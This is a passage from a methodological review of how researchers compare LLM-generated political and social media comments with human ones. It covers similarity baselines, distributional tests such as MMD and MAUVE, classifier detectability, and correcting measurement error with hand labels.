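Text length also affects embedding similarity. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) found higher similarity than expected between real and generated posts on Reddit and YouTube, where posts are long. Long texts on one subject can mention more of the same things. In *Interaction Theater* (2026), an analysis of comments by AI agents, longer comments were also more specific to the posts they appeared under. Generated comments are often longer than human ones, so part of any difference in similarity may come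 from length.

The matching method can also raise scores. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a forum modeled on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and matched each generated comment with the closest real comment in the whole collection. The average similarity was 0.573. Choosing the closest match from a large collection will produce a higher score than using the one comment that a person wrote at that point in the thread, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the simulation would do in the second kind of comparison.

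### Finding the floor

A similarity score is easier to interpret if researchers know what an unrelated comment would score. The simplest way to find out is to shuffle the pairs and compare each generated comment with a real one from a randomly chosen thread. Cirulli and colleagues made a similar comparison between users, checking whether imitations were closer to the user they imitated than to a random one.

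A shuffled baseline should break only the connection under study. If researchers mix comments about immigration with comments about baseball, almost any reply will score above the baseline just by staying on topic. Shuffling within one forum, or among threads about the same bill, is a harder test. *Interaction Theater* found that comments were closer to their own posts than to randomly sampled posts, but the gap was modest, and many short comments were generic enough to fit almost any post.

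To find out whether a model captured a particular person, researchers need a baseline in which the model is given the post but no information about the user. Schwager and colleagues included one. After they trained a Llama model on other users' replies, its average similarity was 0.582 without any information about the user and 0.603 with a biography and history. Most of the score therefore came from the post and the general patterns of replies on X, and information about the individual added only 0.021.

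Before that training, the same user history had raised similarity much more, from 0.385 to 0.580. But without the history, the untrained model wrote replies more than four times as long as the real ones. The history contained examples of both the person's opinions and how short a reply should be, so the larger gain doesn't measure only how well the model learned the opinions.

### Finding the ceiling

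The realistic ceiling for a generated comment's similarity to a real one is the similarity between two human replies to the same post, measured with the same embedding model. Researchers can calculate it without new data if their threads include several direct replies to the post, but published figures are rare. Schwager and colleagues report a floor but not this ceiling.

*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the comments within a Reddit discussion were to one another. In representative threads about celebrities, comments from OASIS, an existing simulator, were much more alike than the real ones. The measure covers whole threads, where some comments answer other comments, so it only approximates the similarity of two replies to one post. But it shows why a ceiling matters. If the real comments in a thread had an average similarity of 0.25 to one another, a generated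 reply with a similarity of 0.25 to a real one would look like a failure on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it would be as close as the real comments were to each other.

*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) gives a rough indication of how similar political comments are when people argue the same stance on the same thread. Some participants wrote with a language model's help and some without, and in both groups the cosine similarity of their comments was only about 0.3. This figure measures shared wording and does not come from sentence embeddings, so it can't serve as a ceiling for embedding similarity. But it shows that people on the same side of an issue may use quite different words.

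In *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs* (Hao, 2026), four OpenAI models each wrote 100 replies to 61 messages from people solving science problems together online. Replies by the same model to the same message had average similarities between 0.72 and 0.80, and replies by different models between 0.44 and 0.60. Hao concludes that the generated replies were not similar to the human ones. But each message had only one human reply, so the study could not measure how similar two human replies would be, and we can't tell whether another person would have come any closer than the models did.

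Other fields have used human agreement as a reference. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with six human experts answering a security survey. It used shuffled answers as a lower baseline and the experts' agreement with one another to estimate how well a model could do. The experts disagreed widely, so a model could hardly have matched all of them. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, compared the tone of simulated reactions to news with randomly chosen tones and with the tone of the most upvoted real comment. A real comment used as a reference will score too well if it is also in the set used to judge it.

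The second person can reply as themselves or try to write what the user would have written. Someone replying as themselves shows how much people vary, but they have their own politics, so a good imitation of the user should come closer to the user's reply than theirs does. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) instead gave 12 people the models' task of writing the next message in someone else's conversation with a chatbot. For political comments, that would mean showing people the thread and the user's history and asking them to write the missing reply. This takes more work, but it measures how predictable the reply was from the information the model had.

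Neither ceiling is a strict maximum. Suppose two human comments have embeddings at right angles, so their similarity is 0. A generated comment whose embedding is halfway between theirs has a similarity of 0.71 to each. It is closer to both comments than they are to each other, even though nobody in the thread wrote anything like it.

The same thing happens in larger threads. Suppose every human embedding is scaled to length 1 and *m* is their average. In a large thread, the average similarity between two human comments is about |*m*|², while a comment whose embedding points in the direction of *m* has an average similarity of |*m*| to them. If the human comments average 0.25 with one another, such a comment would average √0.25, or 0.5. A model could therefore score above the human ceiling by writing a bland reply that touches on what everyone is discussing.

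Researchers should also report how similar the generated comments are to one another. If they score above the human ceiling against real comments and are also much more alike than human comments are, the model is probably writing comments close to the average of the conversation. Yu and colleagues offer a way to check variety across many threads. They repeatedly drew two groups of 150 real threads and compared them on 12 measures, including the average similarity of comments within a thread. Using two statistical tests, they found no difference between the real groups in 94.3% of comparisons. OASIS differed from real discussions on average within-thread similarity in all eight subject areas they tested.

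### What a score says about politics

With a floor and a ceiling, researchers can express a result as

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose one embedding model gives the generated comments a score of 0.40, with a floor of 0.15 for random matching and a ceiling of 0.45 for human replies. The comments have covered 83% of the distance from floor to ceiling. If another embedding model gives the same comments 0.85, with a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.90, they have covered only 50%, despite the higher raw score. This disagreement is a good reason to report results from more than one embedding model.

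A score well above the floor is evidence that generated comments address the same subjects as the real ones, perhaps in similar language, but not that they take the same side. The Voat simulation's researchers checked their embedding scores against human ratings and concluded that a cosine above 0.5 indicated related topics, which is a suitably modest reading. Cao points out that the rating scale used in such checks is mostly about topic, so agreement with it can't show that a measure detects political differences.

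A low score is equally weak evidence of political disagreement. A and B both support the border bill, but A mentions neither the border nor the bill, so the comments alone give an embedding model little basis for connecting them. Adding the original post to both texts would make the subject clearer, but it would also raise every score, including the floor, because each pair would then share a large block of text.

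Researchers can test how much their embeddings reveal about stance by labeling the stance of a sample of human comments and comparing pairs from the same thread. If average similarity is 0.36 for pairs that agree and 0.35 for pairs that disagree, similarity is almost unrelated to stance in that forum. If the averages are 0.45 and 0.25, similarity carries some information about stance, though the score for a single pair could still be misleading.

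## Telling the two sets of comments apart

A distributional comparison can also test whether the generated and human comments differ at all. This is broader than testing for differences in stance or tone, because any regular difference counts, even how often semicolons appear. The methods vary mainly in which differences they can miss.

### Comparing averages

The simplest method is to compare the average features of the two sets, as Münker and colleagues did with political replies on X. They listed each set's averages as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors. The similarity between a prompted model's English replies and the human replies was 0.94 for grammatical features, such as the shares of nouns and conjunctions, and 0.97 for topic, emotion and sentiment.

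A classifier could still pick out the prompted replies, even though these scores look like near-perfect matches. The researchers trained it to distinguish human replies, replies from the prompted model, and replies from the same model after further training on human replies. With the best combination of features, its F1 score for the prompted replies was 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. It scored lower on the other two groups, at about 0.65 each in English.

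The cosine of two lists of averages can be high even when rarer features differ a lot, because the most common features have the most influence on it. Suppose nouns make up 20% of the words in both sets and verbs 15%, but conjunctions make up 2% of the human words and 4% of the generated ones. The cosine is 0.997, although the model uses conjunctions twice as often. Münker and colleagues found that the prompted model used conjunctions differently from people. Reporting the gap for each feature in standard deviations would make such differences easier to see.

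### Maximum mean discrepancy

Averages also hide differences in variety. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect these because it uses the similarities between individual comments. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap between the two sets' averages that any function from a chosen class can produce. In practice, researchers choose a similarity function *k*, called a kernel, and calculate

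MMD² = average *k*(human, human) + average *k*(generated, generated) − 2 × average *k*(human, generated).

If both sets came from the same source, a human comment would be about as similar to a generated comment as to another human one, and the terms would cancel.

The kernel determines which differences the measure can detect. If *k* multiplies the embeddings together number by number and adds up the results, MMD is the distance between the two average embeddings. With a Gaussian kernel, *k* = e^(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two embeddings, MMD can also detect other differences. Gretton and colleagues prove that with a kernel of this kind, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

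For example, suppose half of the human comments have a tone score of −1 and half have +1, while every generated comment scores 0. Both sets average 0, so the distance between averages is 0. With a Gaussian kernel and 2σ² = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 among the human comments, 1 among the generated ones and 0.37 between the sets. MMD² is then 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77, which is above 0 because the generated comments vary less than the human ones.

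Two samples differ even when they come from the same source, so researchers need to know how large an MMD value chance alone could produce. They can pool the comments, then repeatedly shuffle the "human" and "generated" labels and recalculate MMD. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses 2,000 shuffles in one example. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. According to the same paper, values from different kernels aren't comparable.

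Comments by the same person tend to be alike, so shuffling them separately can understate how much the two sets would differ by chance. Researchers should keep each user's comments together when they shuffle. In a paired study, they can instead swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs.

A test that finds no difference does not establish that the sets are the same, because the sample may have been too small. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, also point out that with enough data a test will detect even a trivial difference. They recommend assuming that the sets differ by at least some margin and looking for evidence against that assumption. The margin is hard to choose, but for political comments a sensible guide would be the MMD between two sets of human comments from the same forum in different months.

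### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a model's text matches human text. The score is designed to capture two kinds of error: writing things that people would not write, such as the same phrase over and over, and failing to write things that people do, such as one-word jokes.

A program embeds all the texts, sorts them into clusters of similar ones, and counts what share of each set falls in each cluster. Call the human shares *P* and the generated shares *Q*. The program compares each with a mixture *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, using

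KL(*P*, *R*) = Σ *P*(*j*) log(*P*(*j*) / *R*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over the clusters *j*. The mixture is necessary because a direct comparison of *P* with *Q* would be infinite if the model never produced one kind of comment. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one result for each kind of error. The program rescales these results and plots them as a curve, and MAUVE is the area under the curve. A score of 1 means that the shares are identical.

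MAUVE can miss a difference in stance, which is a serious weakness when comparing political comments. It clusters texts by their embeddings, which mostly reflect the subject of a text. If supporters and opponents of a border bill fall into the same cluster, a model could reverse the balance between them without lowering its score. Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on stories, news and web pages of up to about 750 words, so its results on one-line replies need to be checked separately.

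### Training a classifier

A classifier gives the easiest result to interpret. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every comment as human or generated, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the comments and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Calculate its accuracy on the test comments, which is the number it labels correctly divided by the total.
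5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

The accuracy measures how separable the two sets are. With *n* test comments, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). For 400 comments, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% would rarely occur by chance. For 10,000 comments, it is 0.5 points, so an accuracy of 51% would be statistically significant, though of little practical interest.

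The researcher can also look at which comments the classifier labels most confidently and which features it relies on, although this is easier when the classifier uses a list of features than when it is a large language model. The same user should not appear in both the training and test comments, because the classifier might then recognize that person's habits.

An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the sets are alike. The classifier may be too simple to detect the difference or may have had too few examples. Like the other methods here, it ignores which comment belongs in which thread.

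### Why a t-SNE map is not a test

Many papers plot embeddings with t-SNE, the mapping method that Cirulli and colleagues used, to show that generated and human comments differ. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same map can come from strongly separated groups or barely separated ones, so two separate clouds of points on such a map are not strong evidence that the comments differ.

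The reason lies in how t-SNE decides which points are neighbors. For a comment *a*, it gives every other comment *b* the weight

e^(−*d*(*a*, *b*)²/2σ²) / Σ e^(−*d*(*a*, *c*)²/2σ²),

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings, σ is a scale that t-SNE sets for each comment, and the sum runs over all the other comments *c*. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. The weights don't change, so neither does the map.

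Suppose the squared distance is 1 between comments in the same set and 4 between comments in different sets. Comments from different sets are twice as far apart as comments from the same set. Adding 96 to both squared distances gives 97 and 100. Comments from different sets are now only 1.5% farther apart, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clouds.

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point to the middle of data with two clear groups, the groups disappeared from the map. A t-SNE map can reasonably illustrate a difference that researchers have established by other means, such as the classifier and the original distances in Cirulli and colleagues' study.

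### Nine models on three platforms

In November 2025, Pagan and colleagues published one of the most detailed comparisons of generated and human replies. They tested nine open-weight models. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, a Llama model, had 70 billion.

Each model imitated 250 users on X, 492 users on Reddit's r/politics and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each. In the standard setup, the model received the message to answer and a persona, a short description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. The researchers then trained BERT to distinguish the generated replies from human ones, repeated this three times and averaged the accuracy.

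With persona prompts, accuracy never fell below 85% for any model on any platform. The researchers then calibrated the models, changing the prompts and sometimes the training to make the replies more realistic. In each model's best setup, accuracy was usually about 10 points lower than with persona prompts. For the models that were hardest to detect, it was mostly between 75% and 85%.

Pagan and colleagues don't specify which results their headline figure of 70–80% summarizes, but it fits the most heavily optimized replies better than the others. Ordinary persona prompts will probably produce a figure closer to the first one. The calibration had mixed results. Persona descriptions did not make replies more realistic than a plain prompt did, and the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the small ones.

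The prompts may partly explain why machine-generated comments could be told apart from human ones. They specified one-sentence replies, which suit X better than r/politics, where people often write more. Replies on X were the hardest to detect, and word count was among the most useful clues on Reddit and Bluesky. The researchers suggest that the models have learned X's style better or that it is easier to copy. The length instruction is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference between platforms.

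### Looking human and matching the reply

With persona prompts, the median cosine similarity between generated and real replies was about 0.2 to 0.3. Pagan and colleagues then had the calibrated models write 20 replies to each message and chose either the one closest to the real reply or the one that looked most human. The table gives the medians.

| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
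| Persona prompts | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated, no selection | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated, chosen for looking human | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Calibrated, chosen for similarity to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The last row shows what the models were able to write, not how well they would predict a reply, because choosing the closest candidate requires already having the real reply. Picking the best match also raises the score, as in the Voat simulation.

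Calibration made the replies harder to detect but less similar to the real ones. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what the human said are competing goals, but their data suggest that the two are nearly unrelated within a set of candidate replies. The reply that looked most human was also the closest to the real one in 5% to 10% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. If the goals competed, this overlap should have been below chance. Choosing the most human-looking replies also left similarity about the same as without selection, or slightly higher.

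Similarity may have dropped after calibration because the replies became less bland. Bland replies can score well on embedding similarity, so a model that starts to write with human variety may score lower. Pagan and colleagues don't report a similarity score for pairs of human replies to use as a ceiling, so we can't tell whether the calibrated replies had become worse imitations or had just stopped being bland.

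### Which features gave the models away

To find out what distinguished the two sets of replies, the researchers trained a second classifier on features that people can understand, such as word count, emojis and toxicity. Toxicity was an important feature for nearly all the models. Hashtags and emojis were also important on X, as were reply length and word length on Reddit and Bluesky. After calibration, average word length became the most important feature on all three platforms, and toxicity still mattered.

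These rankings are relative, so word length may have risen to the top because the models got worse at it or because they got better at everything else. The second seems more likely, given that overall accuracy fell.

The researchers also compared 194 categories of vocabulary, covering emotions and subjects such as business and politics. Before calibration, words for positive emotion, affection and optimism often distinguished generated replies from human ones. On Reddit, words for politics, aggression and power did too. Calibration removed many of these differences, especially on X, where only three of the nine models still showed significant ones.

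Reddit had the largest number of statistically significant differences in vocabulary, and Bluesky had the smallest. Pagan and colleagues treat this as evidence that Reddit is harder to imitate. However, each model wrote 9,840 replies for Reddit, 5,000 for X and 1,180 for Bluesky, and a difference of the same size is more likely to be significant in a larger sample. The order of the platforms could therefore partly reflect how much data each one had.

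### Why many comments are easier to classify than one

Pagan and colleagues classified single replies. Other studies average all of a user's comments first, which makes the two sets much easier to separate. Suppose the average word length is one standard deviation higher in generated comments than in human ones. If word length follows a bell curve in both sets, the best rule is to draw a line halfway between the averages and label everything above it "generated". This rule labels about 69% of single comments correctly.

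Averaging *n* independent comments by the same writer leaves the gap unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √*n*. With 16 comments, the gap is therefore four standard deviations wide. In general,

accuracy = Φ(*g*√*n* / 2),

where *g* is the gap for single comments, in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its average. For *g* = 1 and *n* = 16, this is Φ(2), or about 98%.

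Real comments by one person aren't independent, since someone who uses long words in one comment will probably use them in the next. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between comments by the same writer.

| Comments averaged | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 79% |
| 16 | 98% | 84% |
| 52 | over 99.9% | 86% |

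With this correlation, accuracy could never exceed about 87% however many comments were available, because averaging cannot remove the lasting differences between writers.

The calculation helps interpret user-level results near 99%, such as those of Cirulli and colleagues, who averaged about 14 comments per user on one forum and 52 on the other. If the comments were independent, a classifier that was right about 75% of the time on single comments would reach 99% on averages of 14. Equally good imitations could therefore produce a user-level score of 99% and a comment-level score of 75%.

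They could also come from quite different ones. Cirulli and colleagues used a different model, period and kind of classifier, and their classifier sorted users into five groups instead of two. No formula can convert one study's result into the other's. Researchers should at least report how many comments went into each decision, and preferably the accuracy for single comments as well.

### How well people can tell

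*The Collective Turing Test*, also from November 2025, measured how well people distinguish real conversations from generated ones. Its 203 participants saw Reddit posts, each with two conversations side by side, and had to say which was real. The other was written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, with the same structure and comments of about the same length.

People could tell the conversations apart, but not well. They were right 61% of the time overall (66% for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama), and guessing would give 50%. The posts were mostly about subjects such as food, technology, health and sports, so the result may not apply to political arguments.

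A smaller study did use political comments. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, asked 16 people to rate replies from 1 (artificial) to 5 (highly credible). Replies from a Llama 2 model trained on Reddit comments averaged 3.87, slightly more than the 3.71 for real replies. This is weak evidence, because the participants rated replies to only ten comments and the paper gives two different descriptions of the model's training.

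These results are compatible with BERT's 85% accuracy, because BERT trained on thousands of labeled replies by the same model it had to detect, whereas the participants in *The Collective Turing Test* judged six pairs each. A classifier can also combine many small differences that few readers would notice, such as words that are on average a fraction of a letter longer than usual.

Readers may also misjudge the clues they notice. Among the participants who were best at spotting generated conversations, 14% mentioned length, and several complained that the generated text was too long. The researchers had matched the lengths, so they suggest the generated text may have conveyed less information in the same number of words.

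Participants did better with eight comments than with one, but they were close to guessing with 16, whereas a statistical program would benefit from the extra text. The researchers suggest that people found it hard to concentrate on such long threads. The pattern is uncertain because only the result for eight comments differed significantly from the result for one.

Accuracy also depends on the test format, because choosing between a real and a generated text is easier than judging one text alone. In the word-length example, a program that is right 69% of the time on single comments would be right 76% of the time on pairs containing one of each. By the same arithmetic, the participants' 61% corresponds to about 58% on single conversations, so the gap between people and classifiers is probably somewhat larger than the difference between the raw percentages.

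Human judgments are more relevant when the question is whether forum users would notice generated comments. When generated comments replace human ones in a statistical analysis, differences that people overlook can still distort the results.

### What separability has to do with politics

Classifiers can separate texts for reasons unrelated to who or what wrote them. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's demonstrations, the procedure distinguished conference papers about Bayesian statistics from papers about deep learning in every trial, although people had written all of them.

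If every generated comment ended with a period and no human comment did, a classifier would be right 100% of the time, even if the two sets contained the same opinions in the same proportions. High separability can come from length, word choice or punctuation, so by itself it is not evidence that the two sets differ politically.

A real political difference, however, may hardly affect separability. Suppose 50% of the human comments and 60% of the generated ones support a bill, and the rest oppose it. A ten-point error would be serious in a study of public opinion. But a classifier that knew only each comment's stance would be right at most 55% of the time, by labeling supporting comments "generated" and opposing ones "human". Even if every generated comment supported the bill, its accuracy would be 75%.

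Researchers can find out why a classifier can tell the two sets apart by removing possible causes one at a time. To test length, they can train a classifier on word count alone and see how accurate it is. They can then pair each generated comment with a human comment of about the same length and train the full classifier again. If accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, length, or something closely related to it, was most of the reason the classifier could tell the sets apart. Cutting long comments short is a worse solution because a comment that stops in the middle of a sentence is easy to recognize.

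Researchers can check whether a classifier relies on punctuation and formatting by removing hashtags, emojis and capital letters from both sets and repeating the test. They can control for topic by comparing human and generated replies to the same posts. Pagan and colleagues drew their human examples at random, so BERT may have partly learned which subjects came up in each set. Researchers can also train the same classifier on two sets of human comments, for example from different months. If it separates those with 65% accuracy, 50% is too strict a standard for generated comments.

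Researchers can compare comments within one stance to check whether the sets differ in more than their mix of opinions. They label the stance of a sample by hand, keep only the comments that support the bill, and train the classifier to separate the human comments from the generated ones. If it is still right 85% of the time, it is detecting differences in how the comments are written or in the reasons they give, not in how many support the bill.

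## When a measure errs differently on human and generated text

A classifier that is equally accurate on human and generated comments can still bias a comparison between them if its mistakes run in different directions. Suppose it labels 80% of each set correctly, but mostly misses support for a bill in the human comments and mostly finds too much of it in the generated ones. The generated set will then look more supportive even if both contain the same opinions.

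A measure is likely to make different mistakes on human and generated text because the two differ in style. *Under the Surface* (2024) examined 110 social media posts by people and by earlier language models. The models often completed sentences that people had left as fragments. They also followed standard spelling and punctuation, while people often broke the rules on purpose to convey a tone. In the border bill example, B calls the bill "a welcome step", but A writes "about time" and insults the politicians behind it. A classifier would probably recognize B's support more often than A's, and sarcasm would make human comments even harder to classify.

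### A gap that does not exist

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of comments support a bill. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of supporting comments that it labels as support. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other comments that it wrongly labels as support. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text.

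Suppose that half of the comments in both sets support the bill and the false-positive rate is 10% for both. The sensitivity is 70% on human comments and 90% on generated ones. The classifier then reports

- human: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%
- generated: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

The researcher would conclude that the model exaggerates support by ten percentage points, although the true balance of its comments exactly matches that of the human set. The table compares the same human set with this generated set and two other possible ones.

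| Comments | True support | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Observed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 70% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Generated, higher sensitivity | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Generated, equal accuracy | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Generated, less support | 37.5% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40% |

In the third row, the classifier is equally accurate on the generated and human comments, but the false gap doubles to 20 points. In the last row, a real gap of 12.5 points disappears.

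Even identical error rates distort the result, though less dangerously. They multiply the true gap by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If the sensitivity is 70% and the false-positive rate is 10% on both sets, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12, still in the right direction.

### Working backward from the error rates

A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

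true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This gives (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 50% for the human comments and (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 50% for the generated ones, which removes the false gap.

The correction only works with separate error rates for each set of comments. Published error rates usually come from tests on human text. Applying them to both sets in this example would put support among the generated comments at (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 67%. The correction would then widen the false gap from 10 points to 17.

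Fiedler (2026) documented a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A Mistral model judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points.

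The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, called Youden's *J*, was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies every other error. An error of one point in the observed share becomes 1.7 points in the corrected share when *J* is 0.6, and ten points when *J* is 0.1. When Fiedler used separate error rates for the two models, the estimated gap was close to zero, with an interval from about −64 to +53 points. That interval reflects the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to be useful.

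Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each source and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a reason not to use shared error rates, but a small one is weaker evidence that they are safe. On math questions, the judge's *J* did not differ significantly between the models, yet correcting with shared rates still turned a near tie into a clear lead for Qwen.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that a measure's error rates on one kind of text also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The researchers measured these rates on a sample built around AI reviews, which contained no pairs of human reviews, but applied them to human pairs too. They describe the assumption as "plausible but untested".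 Most comparisons of human and generated political comments would rest on a similar untested assumption.

### Correcting with hand labels

A more general method avoids estimating error rates at all. The researcher takes a random sample from each source and has people label it without knowing which comments are generated. For each source separately,

corrected average = machine's average + mean of (human label − machine label).

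The machine's average covers every comment in the set, and the mean difference covers only the hand-labeled sample.

Suppose people label 400 comments from each set in the example and find that 200 in each sample support the bill. Among the human comments, the classifier misses 60 supportive comments and wrongly labels 20 others as supportive. The mean difference between people's labels and the classifier's is (60 − 20) / 400 = 0.10, so the correction raises the classifier's estimate from 40% to 50%. Among the generated comments, the classifier misses 20 supportive comments and wrongly adds 20, so its estimate stays at 50%.

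The same calculation works for stance labels of −1, 0 and 1, and for sentiment scores if people can score tone on the same scale. It is also safer when there are three stances, because a random sample from the set being studied reflects that set's mix of neutral and opposing comments. A classifier may often mistake neutral comments for support but rarely opposing ones, so its false-positive rate for support depends on how many of the non-supporting comments are neutral.

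The precision of the corrected average depends on how much the differences between human and machine labels vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error with 400 labels is 0.5 / √400 = 0.025, so it is accurate to about ±0.05 with 95% confidence. The gap between two sources, each corrected this way, has a wider margin of about ±0.07. Halving either margin takes four times as many labels.

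Hand-labeling 400 comments and ignoring the machine would sometimes be just as precise. When half of the comments support the bill, the human labels themselves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The machine's labels therefore help only if the differences vary less than the human labels do. Prediction-powered inference, the statistical method behind this correction, has a refined version called PPI++ that gives the machine an adjustable weight *λ*:

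corrected average = hand-label average + *λ* × (machine's average on all comments − machine's average on the hand-labeled ones).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier's labels. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. The table gives 95% margins of error for the example, assuming the classifier has labeled so many comments that the average of its labels has almost no sampling error.

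| Method, with 400 hand labels per set | Human comments | Generated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| Simple correction | ±4.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| Best weight | ±3.9 points | ±2.9 points |

The machine helps more with the generated comments because it labels them more accurately.

In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ was the only kind of correction that got the direction right. But with the Mistral judge it put Gemma's lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. With such a poor judge, the result depended mostly on the hand-labeled answers, which may just have been an unlucky sample.

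Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to individual comments. Suppose a researcher hand-labels one comment in 50. Each of these comments gets the machine's label plus 50 times the difference between the human and machine labels, and every other comment keeps the machine's label. If the machine labels a supportive comment 0 and the researcher labels it 1, the comment gets a value of 50, to account for similar mistakes among the unchecked comments. If every comment is equally likely to be selected, the overall average is the same as with the simple correction. The researcher can also check some kinds of comments more often, such as one-line replies, and multiply their differences by a smaller number. The corrected values can then go into a regression, for example to test whether the gap between human and generated comments varies by topic.

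All of this assumes that the hand labels are right, or at least equally wrong for both sources. Labelers also miss sarcasm, especially without the thread, so they should see the same context for every comment. Researchers can only partly hide the source from them because a comment's style often reveals it. Researchers can check for bias by asking labelers afterward which comments they thought were generated. If labelers treated human comments they mistook for generated ones differently from other human comments, their expectations may have influenced the labels.

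### Few tests on matched texts

Few studies have directly tested how much a measure's errors differ between human and generated text. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (Shroff, 2026) tests sentiment scorers on human reviews and AI paraphrases of them, and Shroff knew of no earlier test of this kind. No one appears to have run an equivalent test of stance classifiers on matched political comments.

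Shroff took 5,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, and had two small models rewrite each one without changing its sentiment or main points. Shroff measured sentiment with VADER and a RoBERTa language model trained on tweets.

| Scorer | Human reviews | Qwen paraphrases | Gemma paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| VADER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 68.4% |

The scorer was more accurate on the paraphrases than on the originals in three of the four comparisons. VADER was less accurate on Gemma's paraphrases, so generated text isn't always easier to score. Shroff suggests that rewriting removes personal quirks and leaves more typical expressions of praise or complaint. The paraphrases may also have expressed the sentiment more strongly than the originals, in which case the texts themselves differed.

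The paper's explanation of RoBERTa's gain contains a mistake. Shroff reports that 573 Qwen paraphrases got a different label from the original review, with 291 improvements and 282 losses. That split would raise accuracy by only 0.2 points. A gain of 5.8 points on 5,000 reviews requires about 290 more improvements than losses, so 291 is probably the net gain.

The size of the false gap these scorers would create depends on the direction of their errors, which the accuracy figures don't show. If RoBERTa misclassifies positive and negative reviews equally often, its errors cancel when half the reviews are positive, and it scores 50% of both the human reviews and the paraphrases as positive. With the same error pattern but 80% positive reviews, it would score about 69% of the human reviews and 73% of Qwen's paraphrases as positive. That false gap of 3.5 points is modest, but it may be larger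 for political comments, which state opinions less plainly than reviews do.

Shroff also found that ignoring the 14% of reviews on which RoBERTa was least confident raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 88.9%. Doing this could distort a comparison of human and generated comments. In a separate collection of tweets, RoBERTa was less confident about sarcastic ones, so dropping uncertain cases would probably remove more sarcasm from the human set and make the remaining human comments look more like the generated ones.

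*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) illustrates a check that studies of political comments usually lack. The researchers had trained a classifier on human fiction to recognize different kinds of setting. Before using it on AI-written stories, they had two people label 600 sentences from those stories, covering four models and two languages. The classifier's accuracy was between 77.3% and 85.3% for most combinations of model and language. The two people initially agreed on 79.2% of the sentences, so much of the classifier's error may come from ambiguous sentences. A similar check on generated political comments would take one or two people a few days.

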